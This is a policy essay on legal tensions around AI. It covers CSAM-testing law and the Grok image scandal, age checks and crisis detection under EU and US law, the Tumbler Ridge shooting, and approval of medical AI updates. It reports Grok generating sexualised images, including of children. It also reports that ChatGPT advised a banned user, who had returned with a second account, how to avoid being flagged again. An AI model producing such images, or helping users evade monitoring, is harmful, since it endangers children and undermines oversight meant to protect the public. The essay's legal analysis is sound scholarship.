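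American providers must report to NCMEC any CSAM they discover, which is why OpenAI keeps such images even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Since 2024 providers have had to preserve reported material for a year, because the earlier, shorter period often left the police too little time to investigate. Reports can lead to offenders, as in the *Anderegg* case, which began when Meta reported images sent on Instagram. But the number of reports is a poor measure of a model's safety, because a company that detects little also reports little. The Stanford study also found that NCMEC and the police are left to work out which reported images are AI-generated.

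### Was the law to blame for the Grok scandal?

Over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to produce an estimated three million sexualised images. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an article from the US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), reports that about 23,000 of them depicted children. NAAG describes these images as child sexual abuse material, but the count is an estimate and does not establish that each one met the legal definition. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI, which makes Grok.

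xAI has given little explanation of the cause. *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes a post in which Grok's account apologised for one image and called it "a failure in safeguards". But the chatbot wrote the apology in response to a user's prompt, so it is not evidence of what xAI knew or had tested. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply that dismissed the press.

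Pfefferkorn used the scandal to renew her call for a safe harbour. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that companies like xAI "can and should do more", but that current law also frightens companies away from rigorous testing. Newser reports that she compared the situation to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department protected researchers only after major Russian hacks.

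She is right about the law in general, but Grok is a weak example of its effects. More than 99 per cent of the sexualised images did not depict children, and xAI could have lawfully tested whether Grok would undress people by using photographs of consenting adults. Blocking such edits for everyone would probably have prevented many of the images of children too, without any illegal testing. xAI had also restricted Grok by mid-January, according to Stanford HAI's list of her media appearances, *Riana Pfefferkorn*, although American law on testing had not changed. Missing safeguards therefore explain the images much better than the limits on testing do.

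The law might still matter after a company has taken the obvious precautions. A developer that blocks nearly all sexual edits needs to know which unusual requests still get through, and lawful tests with images of adults may not reveal the ones that involve children. There is no public sign that xAI had reached that stage.

### Objections to a wide exemption

A general defence for "safety testing" would be easy to abuse. Someone caught with illegal images could claim to have been testing a model, and a technical background would make the claim sound plausible. According to his résumé, the defendant in *Anderegg* was a software engineer with experience of AI models. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. The British system is stricter because the government must authorise testers in advance, so a suspect cannot invent a research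 purpose afterwards.

A test can also harm real people. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found a web page with links to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Testing such a model may create a new abusive image of a real person. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that even images in which no real child is recognisable may normalise abuse and make it easier for some people to start offending. These risks are good reasons to run as few direct tests as possible and to use lawful substitutes wherever these are sufficient.

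The material might also leak. Ordinary red-teaming produces a detailed record of what defeated the safeguards, so that engineers can fix the problem and repeat the test. Here, that record could help offenders. Parliament appears to have anticipated this, since regulations under the British Act can exempt testers from offences that include possessing written guidance on abusing children. Authorised testers will need to keep enough information for engineers to fix the model, while destroying the images and restricting access to the notes.

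According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the government plans to have experts in AI and child safety oversee protecting data and preventing leaks. The experts are also supposed to look after the testers, because viewing this material can cause lasting psychological harm. An exemption open to every developer would be hard to supervise to that standard.

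### Is this a strict conflict?

The duties do not strictly conflict, because none of these laws requires a developer to prove its safeguards by making illegal images. A developer can obey both the criminal law and the AI Act by filtering its training data, blocking sexual images of real people and checking the results with lawful tests, but it will be less certain how well its safeguards work. There is still a trade-off between the duties, because the criminal law protects children from one source of abusive images but makes it harder for developers to find weaknesses that could produce many more. The duties would strictly conflict if a regulator accepted safeguards as "adequate" only after a direct test, in a country that gave testers no defence. The developer would then need someone else's permission to comply with both, like the drug makers in *PLIVA*.

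The British approach is the best of the current options, but it has not yet solved the problem. Once the regulations exist, an authorised body could test a model directly and tell the developer what to fix, but section 111 does not oblige developers to submit their models. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a call for a mandatory duty to use the testing provision. Without one, the least careful companies may choose not to take part. The defence also does not apply abroad. An American developer could learn from a British tester that its model had failed, but its staff could not lawfully receive the images or repeat the test in the United States.

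No test can achieve the government's stated aim of ensuring that AI systems are "incapable" of producing CSAM. If 3,000 independent attempts produced no illegal image, a tester could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. On a service that received a million such attempts, nearly 1,000 could still succeed.

Testing before release also cannot cover changes people make to a model after downloading it. Offenders retrain ordinary image models to produce CSAM and sell the results. The 2026 Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying such a model, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, but the offence was not yet in force as of August 2026. The Home Office says the offence is not aimed at ordinary AI developers.

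## Age checks and crisis detection versus limits on profiling

Companies may lawfully check users' ages and look for signs that someone is in danger, and governments increasingly expect them to do both, but data protection law limits how they can do it. A company has to learn something about every user to identify the children, and it has to analyse very private conversations to notice that someone is suicidal. In Europe, these limits have encouraged age checks that reveal less about people, but they probably also kept a suicide-prevention tool out of the EU for several years. The limits had little influence on OpenAI's decision in 2025 not to tell the police about a user who killed eight people the following year.

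### The duties to protect minors

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. It also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, describes the duty to take protective measures as very vague and notes that its meaning became clearer only when the Commission published non-binding guidelines in summer 2025.

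Article 28(3) does not require a platform to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. A platform can comply with Article 28 by making its service safer for everybody, for example by stopping strangers from messaging users who have not agreed to it. Article 28 and data minimisation therefore do not strictly conflict. But a platform that wants to reserve some features for adults needs a way to tell who the adults are, and so faces a trade-off between the two.

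It is also unclear whether Article 28 covers chatbots. The article applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. That hardly describes a private conversation with ChatGPT. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported in August that the EU had put ChatGPT in the DSA's top tier. That tier covers very large search engines and very large platforms, which must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors. These duties start four months after designation, so OpenAI will probably have to meet them from around the end of December 2026, even if Article 28 does not cover ChatGPT.

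The UK is stricter about the age check itself. Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. Asking users to tick a box does not count. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with one another or generate pornography.

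California's SB 243, a statute on "companion" chatbots that has applied since January 2026, also requires an operator that *knows* a user is a minor to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. This gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Another California statute reduces the problem from January 2027 by requiring operating systems to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps. A company whose app receives this signal can no longer claim not to know that a user is a minor, and it doesn't receive the user's date of birth.

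### What the EU's data protection authorities accept

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, accept that Article 28 can be a legal basis for processing personal data. The platform must demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It should avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 alone.

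In a factsheet on the 2025 draft, the EDPB (2025) gives requests for government-issued identity documents as an example of a method to avoid. If an age range is enough, the platform should not verify the exact date of birth. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) takes the same view in *Decoding Article 28 of the DSA*, explaining that a platform can protect minors without knowing who its users are.

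Companies and other respondents objected to the limit on storage, according to the EDPB's report on its consultation. They argued that a platform could not adjust its settings as children grew up if it was not allowed to store their age. For example, if a platform restricts users under 16 and records a 14-year-old only as "under 16", it will not know when to lift the restrictions. The final guidelines partly address this objection by accepting that a legal basis outside the DSA may justify storing the age.

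The platform can often protect a user without keeping her date of birth on file. It could leave the restrictions on until she asks to remove them, then run a second age check, which takes her a minute. Privacy law improves the design here because the platform gives up data it didn't need to protect her. This works less well for a chatbot that adapts its tone to the user's age, because it needs her approximate age every time she opens it.

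### Documents, faces and behaviour

Most age checks use an identity document, an estimate based on the user's face, or an inference from their behaviour. In a newer method, an app on the user's phone confirms that they are old enough.

| Method | Errors | Data the checker receives | Harm if the data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Few if the document is genuine, but a child can borrow a parent's and some adults have none | Name, date of birth, photograph, document number | Identity theft, and proof that a named person used the service |
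| Face estimation | Often several years in either direction | A picture of the face, which the software can delete at once or analyse on the phone | Little if the company deleted the picture; otherwise serious, since people cannot replace their faces |
| Behaviour | Varies with the model and with how much someone has used the service | Few new details, but a continuing analysis of the user's activity | Exposure of habits, and of a label marking someone as a probable child |
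| Proof from an app | Few if the issuer checked properly, though a child can borrow a phone | Whether the user is above the age limit | Very little |

Facial age estimation is least useful close to the age limit. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate software was wrong by about three years on average. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, a service that admits everyone who looks at least 18 will admit about 23 per cent of 15-year-olds. Requiring users to look at least 25 reduces that figure to less than 1 per cent, but then about 89 per cent of 20-year-olds have to prove their age another way, usually with a document.

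Inferring age from behaviour has the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software correctly flags 90 per cent of the minors but also flags 5 per cent of the adults. It will restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. If every misjudged adult sends in a document, the company or its contractor will receive 45,000 of them. That is a twentieth of the 900,000 it would receive if it asked every adult, but still enough to attract thieves.

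In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers, disclosed that someone had broken into a contractor's customer-support system and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages. A company that deletes most pictures immediately may therefore still accumulate sensitive documents through its appeals process, a risk that engineers and regulators can easily overlook.

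RPC's *European Data Protection Board adopts statement on age assurance technologies* summarises advice the Board gave before the leak. The Board said companies should not rely on users to state their own age, should store data on the user's device where possible, and should ideally delete it as soon as the check is complete. If the contractor had deleted each document after deciding the appeal, the thieves would have found only documents from pending cases. Following data protection principles more closely would have made the age check safer without making it less accurate.

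The Commission wants to avoid the document store. In a presentation on the EU's age-verification app, Tsitsou (2026) describes it as free software that each member state can adapt, with five states testing it first. The Commission planned to add zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The user would first show her age to a trusted issuer, and the app could then prove to a website that she is over 18 without disclosing her name or date of birth. This is probably the best of the four methods for a single age limit if enough people can use it, although it cannot verify that the person holding the phone is its owner.

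### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) announced that ChatGPT's consumer versions would use behaviour to estimate whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18. Users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up already received extra safeguards, so the new system mainly concerns minors who said they were older or gave no age. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*, the system uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and any age the user has stated. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

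OpenAI delayed its age-prediction system in the EU. In January, Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the system would arrive there in the coming weeks, a delay meant to account for "regional requirements". In a later paper on youth safety in Europe, OpenAI described the system as already launched elsewhere but still promised it for the EU "soon". In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI was introducing, for every under-18 user it could detect, a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings.

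The phrase "regional requirements" could refer to the GDPR, the DSA or both. The GDPR is a plausible cause, because estimating age from someone's activity is profiling, and OpenAI has to store the result for ChatGPT to apply the safeguards the next day. Under the Board's guidelines, Article 28 alone would not justify storing that result permanently. OpenAI would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in protecting young users, and would have to document why the profiling was necessary. Meeting these requirements takes time but doesn't rule out the system.

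If the GDPR did cause the delay, European teenagers who gave their real age kept their safeguards, but those who had lied about it temporarily went without a protection. How much they lost depends on how accurately the system recognises them. An independent test of its error rates, broken down by age and country, would show whether the profiling justifies the loss of privacy.

### The American conflict over checking a child's age

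In the United States, a federal privacy law came closer to blocking age checks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 generally requires a service to obtain a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Several states now require websites to verify ages. A site that does this by analysing pictures of visitors' faces will collect pictures of some children under 13 before its operator knows that it needs their parents' consent. The law firm Pillsbury calls this somewhat paradoxical, because technology for protecting children could itself trigger duties under COPPA.

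On 25 February 2026, the FTC, which enforces COPPA, announced that it would not take action against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a service must use the data only for the age check, keep it no longer than the check requires, give clear notice, protect the data, ensure that contractors protect it too, and use a reasonably accurate method.

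Before that, some services may have faced a strict conflict, but only if a state's law required a method that unavoidably collected children's data. Where a state accepted a check through a payment card or an app, the service could obey both laws. Getting parental consent for every visitor who might be a child was never realistic.

The FTC's solution resembles the promise not to prosecute that Pfefferkorn suggested for people who test image models, and it has the same weakness. PPC Land points out that the policy statement does not amend COPPA or its implementing rule. The FTC's promise also does not bind state attorneys general, who can enforce COPPA themselves. Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026) reports that the FTC intends to review the rule formally, which could produce a more lasting exception. Until then, services have a fairly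 safe way to check ages, under conditions much like those the European authorities impose.

### Europe's plan for wider age checks

On the day the EDPB adopted its guidelines, the European Commission proposed a regulation, the EU KIDS Act, that would make age checks far more common. Dreyer explains that social networks and video platforms with certain risky features could no longer let children under 15 open accounts on their own. Parents could open a limited account for a child of 13 or 14. Companies would have six months to establish the ages of existing users, and would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age was still unknown. They could skip the check if they were highly certain that a user was old enough, for instance because the account was very old or had a credit card attached.

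The proposal also contains design rules for AI companions and general chatbots. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that it requires "privacy preserving" age checks and that the EU's own app would be one acceptable method. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, warned that collecting ages, credentials and links between children and their parents would attract criminals. Levinzon (2026) makes a similar point in *The EU KIDS Act Could Put Young Gamers' Privacy at Risk* about gaming platforms, which already hold voice communications and lists of friends. Both have commercial interests in the debate. Levinzon, for example, co-founded a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get round age checks. However, the Discord leak supports their warnings.

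The European Data Protection Supervisor, which has no product to sell, reached some of the same conclusions. *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (Meineck, 2026) summarises the Supervisor's 27-page opinion, published on 12 November. The Supervisor supports EU-wide rules to protect young people but finds the planned checks too broad and too easy to evade. It wants the duty to check ages to begin only when suitable technology is available throughout the EU, and the Commission's app is not finished. LaCasse reports that Australian teenagers have found fairly easy ways around their country's ban on social media accounts.

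The Supervisor also recommends making the services themselves safer, with less addictive design and more protective default settings for adults as well as children. Companies can do this without age data, and it helps children whom an age check would have missed. But it cannot replace every check. A chatbot that refuses sexual conversations with everyone protects children without profiling anyone, but adults lose access to something lawful, and companies will resist a rule that drives away customers. Asking users to prove their age with an app seems reasonable for features like these, but it would be hard to justify before every ordinary conversation.

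### Facebook's suicide-risk tool

Detecting a crisis requires more sensitive data than checking an age. The clearest example of a protection that Europeans did not get dates from 2017, when Facebook began using software to look for posts by people who might be suicidal. Fortune (2017) reported that the software searched for clues such as a friend's comment asking "Are you ok?" and alerted specially trained staff. The staff could suggest a helpline to the user or to friends, and sometimes they called the local authorities. In one month, first responders checked on more than 100 people after alerts from the software.

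Such a call can also do harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* quotes Natasha Duarte, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thought the biggest risk was a false alarm that brought the police to someone's door.

In November 2017 Facebook announced that the tool would eventually be available worldwide, except in the EU. The usual explanation is the GDPR, which was due to apply six months later. VICE News quoted a lawyer, Ashley Winton, arguing that Facebook would need every user's explicit consent under both the existing law and the GDPR. Becker's Hospital Review later stated that the GDPR was the reason. But when WIRED asked Facebook, a spokesperson mentioned local sensitivity around the subject and did not specifically mention data protection law (*Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's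 why*).

Winton's reading of the law is plausible, because a guess that someone is suicidal is special category data about health. Facebook now states that its algorithms are not intended to diagnose any condition, but this probably doesn't exempt it, since the GDPR's ban on processing such data can also cover inferences. The GDPR has an exception for protecting a person's vital interests, but only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The exception might cover calling an ambulance for someone who has lost consciousness, but it is a poor basis for scanning the posts of millions of people who could answer a request for consent.

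Facebook did not face conflicting duties, because no law required it to run the tool. It chose to offer the tool only in some places, probably in large part because of privacy law. In November 2020, three years after the tool launched elsewhere, Facebook's subsidiary Instagram announced a less intrusive version for the EU. This version could automatically hide or remove posts about self-harm, but it did not send them to staff who could contact emergency services. The company said it was still discussing that step with regulators.

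The size of the loss is uncertain. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Facebook said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in a year. Some of those people may have been in no danger, or may have had friends who were already calling for help, so the figure doesn't show how many lives were saved. Comparing similar regions with and without the tool would give much better evidence.

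### Crisis detection in chatbots

People now send chatbots many of the messages they once posted for their friends. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Software that recognised all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would also raise about 800,000 false alarms. No company could send the police to all these people, and a sympathetic answer and a helpline number would help most of them more.

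California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without any personal information about users. SB 243 does not require operators to notify parents or the police.

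An operator can meet this duty without keeping a file on anyone. Its software detects a worrying message, shows the referral, adds one to a counter and keeps nothing else. The automatic filters that protect business customers' conversations under zero data retention work similarly. This design is sensible for a clear statement, such as a threat to take an overdose tonight, but weaker when someone's condition worsens over several weeks and each message alone resembles ordinary sadness. Detecting that decline requires a record of earlier conversations, which creates the kind of health profile that the GDPR restricts.

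Even crisis detection that stores nothing is legally uncertain in the EU, because the GDPR also applies to momentary processing. The Board's guidelines confirm that legitimate interests can support voluntary searches for illegal content, but a message from a suicidal person is not illegal. A chatbot maker could ask users for explicit consent at sign-up, but those who refused might include people who needed help. The authorities could remove this uncertainty by stating that a company may detect a crisis to show a helpline, if it stores nothing about the user's health.

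Companies also set limits of their own. OpenAI said in August 2025 that people trained on its policies review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. No statute required this policy. A month later OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent when a teenager with a linked account appears to be in acute distress. The protection a young user receives in a crisis thus depends partly on whether OpenAI knows she is young.

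### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Canadian police confirmed hearing from OpenAI after the attack.

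*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, an American law firm that has sued OpenAI, relays press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the leadership decided against it. Edelson adds that OpenAI also defended a high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

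Privacy law did not prevent OpenAI from detecting the danger, since its software found the account and its staff read the conversations. The law does not seem to have prevented a referral either. Canada's federal privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or on its own initiative to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is about to break the law. These exceptions permit but do not require a referral, and a cautious lawyer might have doubted whether the conversations in June 2025 met them. But in its letter, OpenAI relies on its own threshold and does not claim that any statute prevented a referral.

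OpenAI's next step, making its criteria more flexible, is better evidence. It did this because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI could make this change without a new statute or a regulator's permission, so the old threshold was a choice. OpenAI did consider privacy when it set that threshold, since O'Leary describes a balance between users' privacy and public safety, but a company's concern for privacy is different from a legal ban. No one can know whether a referral in June would have stopped an attack the following February.

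The attacker returned to ChatGPT with a second account after being banned. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it discovered this account only after the police had released the attacker's name. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, reviewed large parts of both accounts and found long violent fantasies and discussions of weapons. In the second account, the chatbot also gave advice on how to avoid being flagged again. Follman could not find out whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged that account.

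Data protection law could matter more at this stage. To recognise banned users who return, a company has to keep details about them, such as phone numbers or device characteristics, perhaps for years. Under the GDPR, it would have to justify keeping them that long and might have to answer requests for erasure. Preventing violence is a strong justification, so the law would probably allow the company to keep the details but affect how long it keeps them and who may see them.

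OpenAI decided against referring the user to the police, though some of its staff wanted to. If the user had lived in the EU, the law might have required the referral. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life is likely to take place must promptly inform the authorities. ChatGPT is arguably a hosting service because it stores users' conversations for them. The duty does not require the threat to be imminent, so it is broader than OpenAI's threshold in June 2025.

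The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation related to the shooting, and that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. If the court upholds it, the documents might show whether anyone at OpenAI raised a privacy statute as an obstacle in June 2025, or whether the discussion was only about the company's own threshold.

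## Updating medical AI versus renewed approval

The duties on both sides of this conflict protect patients, and privacy law isn't involved. Regulators approve a medical device in a fixed form, and a significant change can require new approval. But an AI model can lose accuracy as patients and equipment change, and its software needs prompt security fixes. Waiting for approval leaves patients with the old version, while updating without it gives them a version that nobody outside the company has checked.

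Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to pick out breast X-rays that may show cancer. The manufacturer tested the tool on images from older machines and obtained approval for that version. The hospital then buys new machines whose images have more contrast, and the tool starts flagging many healthy women. Device law requires the manufacturer to monitor its product after sale and correct faults, so the manufacturer retrains the model on images from the new machines. The retrained model gives different answers from the approved one, and the manufacturer may need a new assessment before hospitals can use it.

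All of these duties come from legislation, but they rarely strictly conflict, because the duty to correct a fault does not specify how. While waiting for approval, the manufacturer can warn hospitals or tell them not to use the tool with the new machines, though patients then lose some of the tool's benefit. A strict conflict would arise only if no interim measure made the tool safe enough to keep on sale until the fix was approved.

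### How much accuracy models lose

The mammography example is close to a real case. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial AI tool on past images from about 56,000 women in a British screening programme. After a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, the tool flagged roughly three times as many women for further tests, although the AI had not changed. The researchers could correct the problem without retraining the model by setting a separate cut-off score for each version of the equipment's software.

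Designing a medical model to cope with changes in how data is recorded can reduce the need for updates. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor and colleagues trained models on older intensive-care records from an American hospital and tested them on later ones. For a model that predicts deaths, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. After the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, the AUC of one such model fell by 0.29. It fell by only 0.06 when the researchers grouped the raw data into broader medical concepts.

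A change in the data does not always make a model less accurate. Kore and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the images changed noticeably while the model's measured accuracy did not. A manufacturer that retrained its model whenever the data shifted would make many unnecessary changes, each with its own risks.

### What counts as a change in the EU

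Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), most AI tools that read scans need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must approve in advance any change that could affect safety or performance. For medium-risk software, which probably includes most scan readers, the manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. Retraining a model may or may not count as a substantial change.

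The AI Act will add a second test from August 2028, which is whether a change counts as a "substantial modification". A change counts if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. The two tests can give different results. For example, an update that stopped the mammography tool from logging which model version read each image could violate the AI Act's requirements without making the tool any worse at finding cancer.

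National device regulators coordinate through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). Its guidance on applying both laws, *MDCG 2025-6*, confirms that substantial modification is an "autonomous concept" under the AI Act (MDCG, 2025). The Commission still has to write guidelines on the concept, and someone then has to work out how they apply to medical devices. Until then, manufacturers have to guess what the concept means for their devices. *MDCG 2025-6* does reduce duplication by letting the notified body check both sets of requirements in one procedure.

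MDCG also describes a way to avoid repeated assessments. A manufacturer can specify future changes in its technical documentation, and the notified body can check them during the first assessment. These changes do not count as substantial modifications when the manufacturer later makes them, and MDCG says they should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. For example, the manufacturer of the mammography tool could plan to retrain it for each new type of X-ray machine and set the tests that every new version must pass.

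This approach has two difficulties. MDCG states that its guidance is not legally binding. The guidance also introduces the idea with systems that "continue to learn" after sale, while most manufacturers lock their models and occasionally retrain them in the laboratory. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification excludes any change planned in the first assessment, so planned updates to a locked model should also qualify, but a cautious notified body might disagree.

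A hospital that builds its own AI tool for reading scans does not need a notified body if it meets the MDR's conditions for devices made and used within a health institution. MDCG therefore does not regard the tool as high-risk under the AI Act. The hospital can retrain the tool more quickly, but nobody outside the hospital checks the result first.

### Two reasons to leave an old model alone

The legal pressure against change is clearest for older devices. Many still rely on certificates issued under the directives that the MDR replaced, and may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. They lose this permission if the manufacturer makes a significant change to their design or intended purpose. In separate guidance, MDCG notes that notified bodies can no longer issue new certificates under the old directives. A manufacturer therefore needs full MDR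 certification before replacing the algorithm in such a device. Bug fixes and security updates generally do not count as significant changes, so manufacturers can still make them.

The AI Act's exemption for older systems whose design stays the same creates a similar incentive not to update. MDCG had assumed that each copy of a device sold after the start date would have to comply with the Act. Cuatrecasas explains that the July 2026 amendment clarified that the exemption covers the type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit before August 2028 can keep selling identical ones afterwards. An exempt device often won't have been assessed under the Act, so it may have no plan for future changes approved under it. Its manufacturer might then have to choose between leaving the model unchanged and taking on all the high-risk duties at once.

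### What the device reform would change

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming the device rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would require notified bodies to sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without prior notice, those it must report first, and those that need approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a plan for future changes, which would give such plans a firm legal basis in device law.

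The proposal would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission could write AI requirements into device law instead. Parliament wanted the July 2026 amendment to move all regulated products this way, but the final text moved only machinery. If the reform passes, the AI Act's separate test for substantial modification would no longer apply to the mammography tool.

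The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text for revising the MDR and IVDR, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and must also agree the final text with the member states.

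MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, strongly supports simpler rules for device changes and an end to recertification every five years, but the German testing organisations' association, TÜV-Verband, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. The reform would put some software in a lower risk class and reduce notified bodies' involvement with medium-risk devices, so some updates would be faster partly because fewer people would examine them. The Commission estimated that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year, but it did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered one neither necessary nor appropriate.

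### Approving updates in advance in the United States

American manufacturers generally need a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress gave them an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the specified changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their likely effects.

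Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of sick patients it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The manufacturer kept the patients in the final test separate from those in the training data, so that the model could not score well by memorizing them. It also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

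Few devices have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Only 28 (16.7 per cent) included a plan. In radiology, which covers most devices that read scans, the share was 15 of 125 (12 per cent), compared with 30 per cent in all other fields combined. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, after most of these manufacturers had applied, so the share may have risen since.

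In the same study, the median review took 162 days and the slowest took 887, which suggests how much time a plan can save. If the mammography tool wrongly flagged an extra 500 women a month, a 162-day wait would add about 2,700 false alarms, unless the hospital stopped using the tool. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from SAGES, an American surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could make patients wait longer for improvements in surgical AI.

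The table compares four possible changes to a scan reader:

| Change | United States | EU now | EU under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the results unchanged | Usually no new review | Usually no new approval | Probably no prior approval |
| Retraining for a new scanner, under an approved plan | No new submission | Legally uncertain | Allowed as agreed with the notified body |
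| The same retraining without a plan | New submission if the effect could be significant | Depends on whether the change is substantial | Depends on which of the three groups it falls into |
| Detecting a different disease | Usually a new submission | Usually a new assessment | Probably needs approval |

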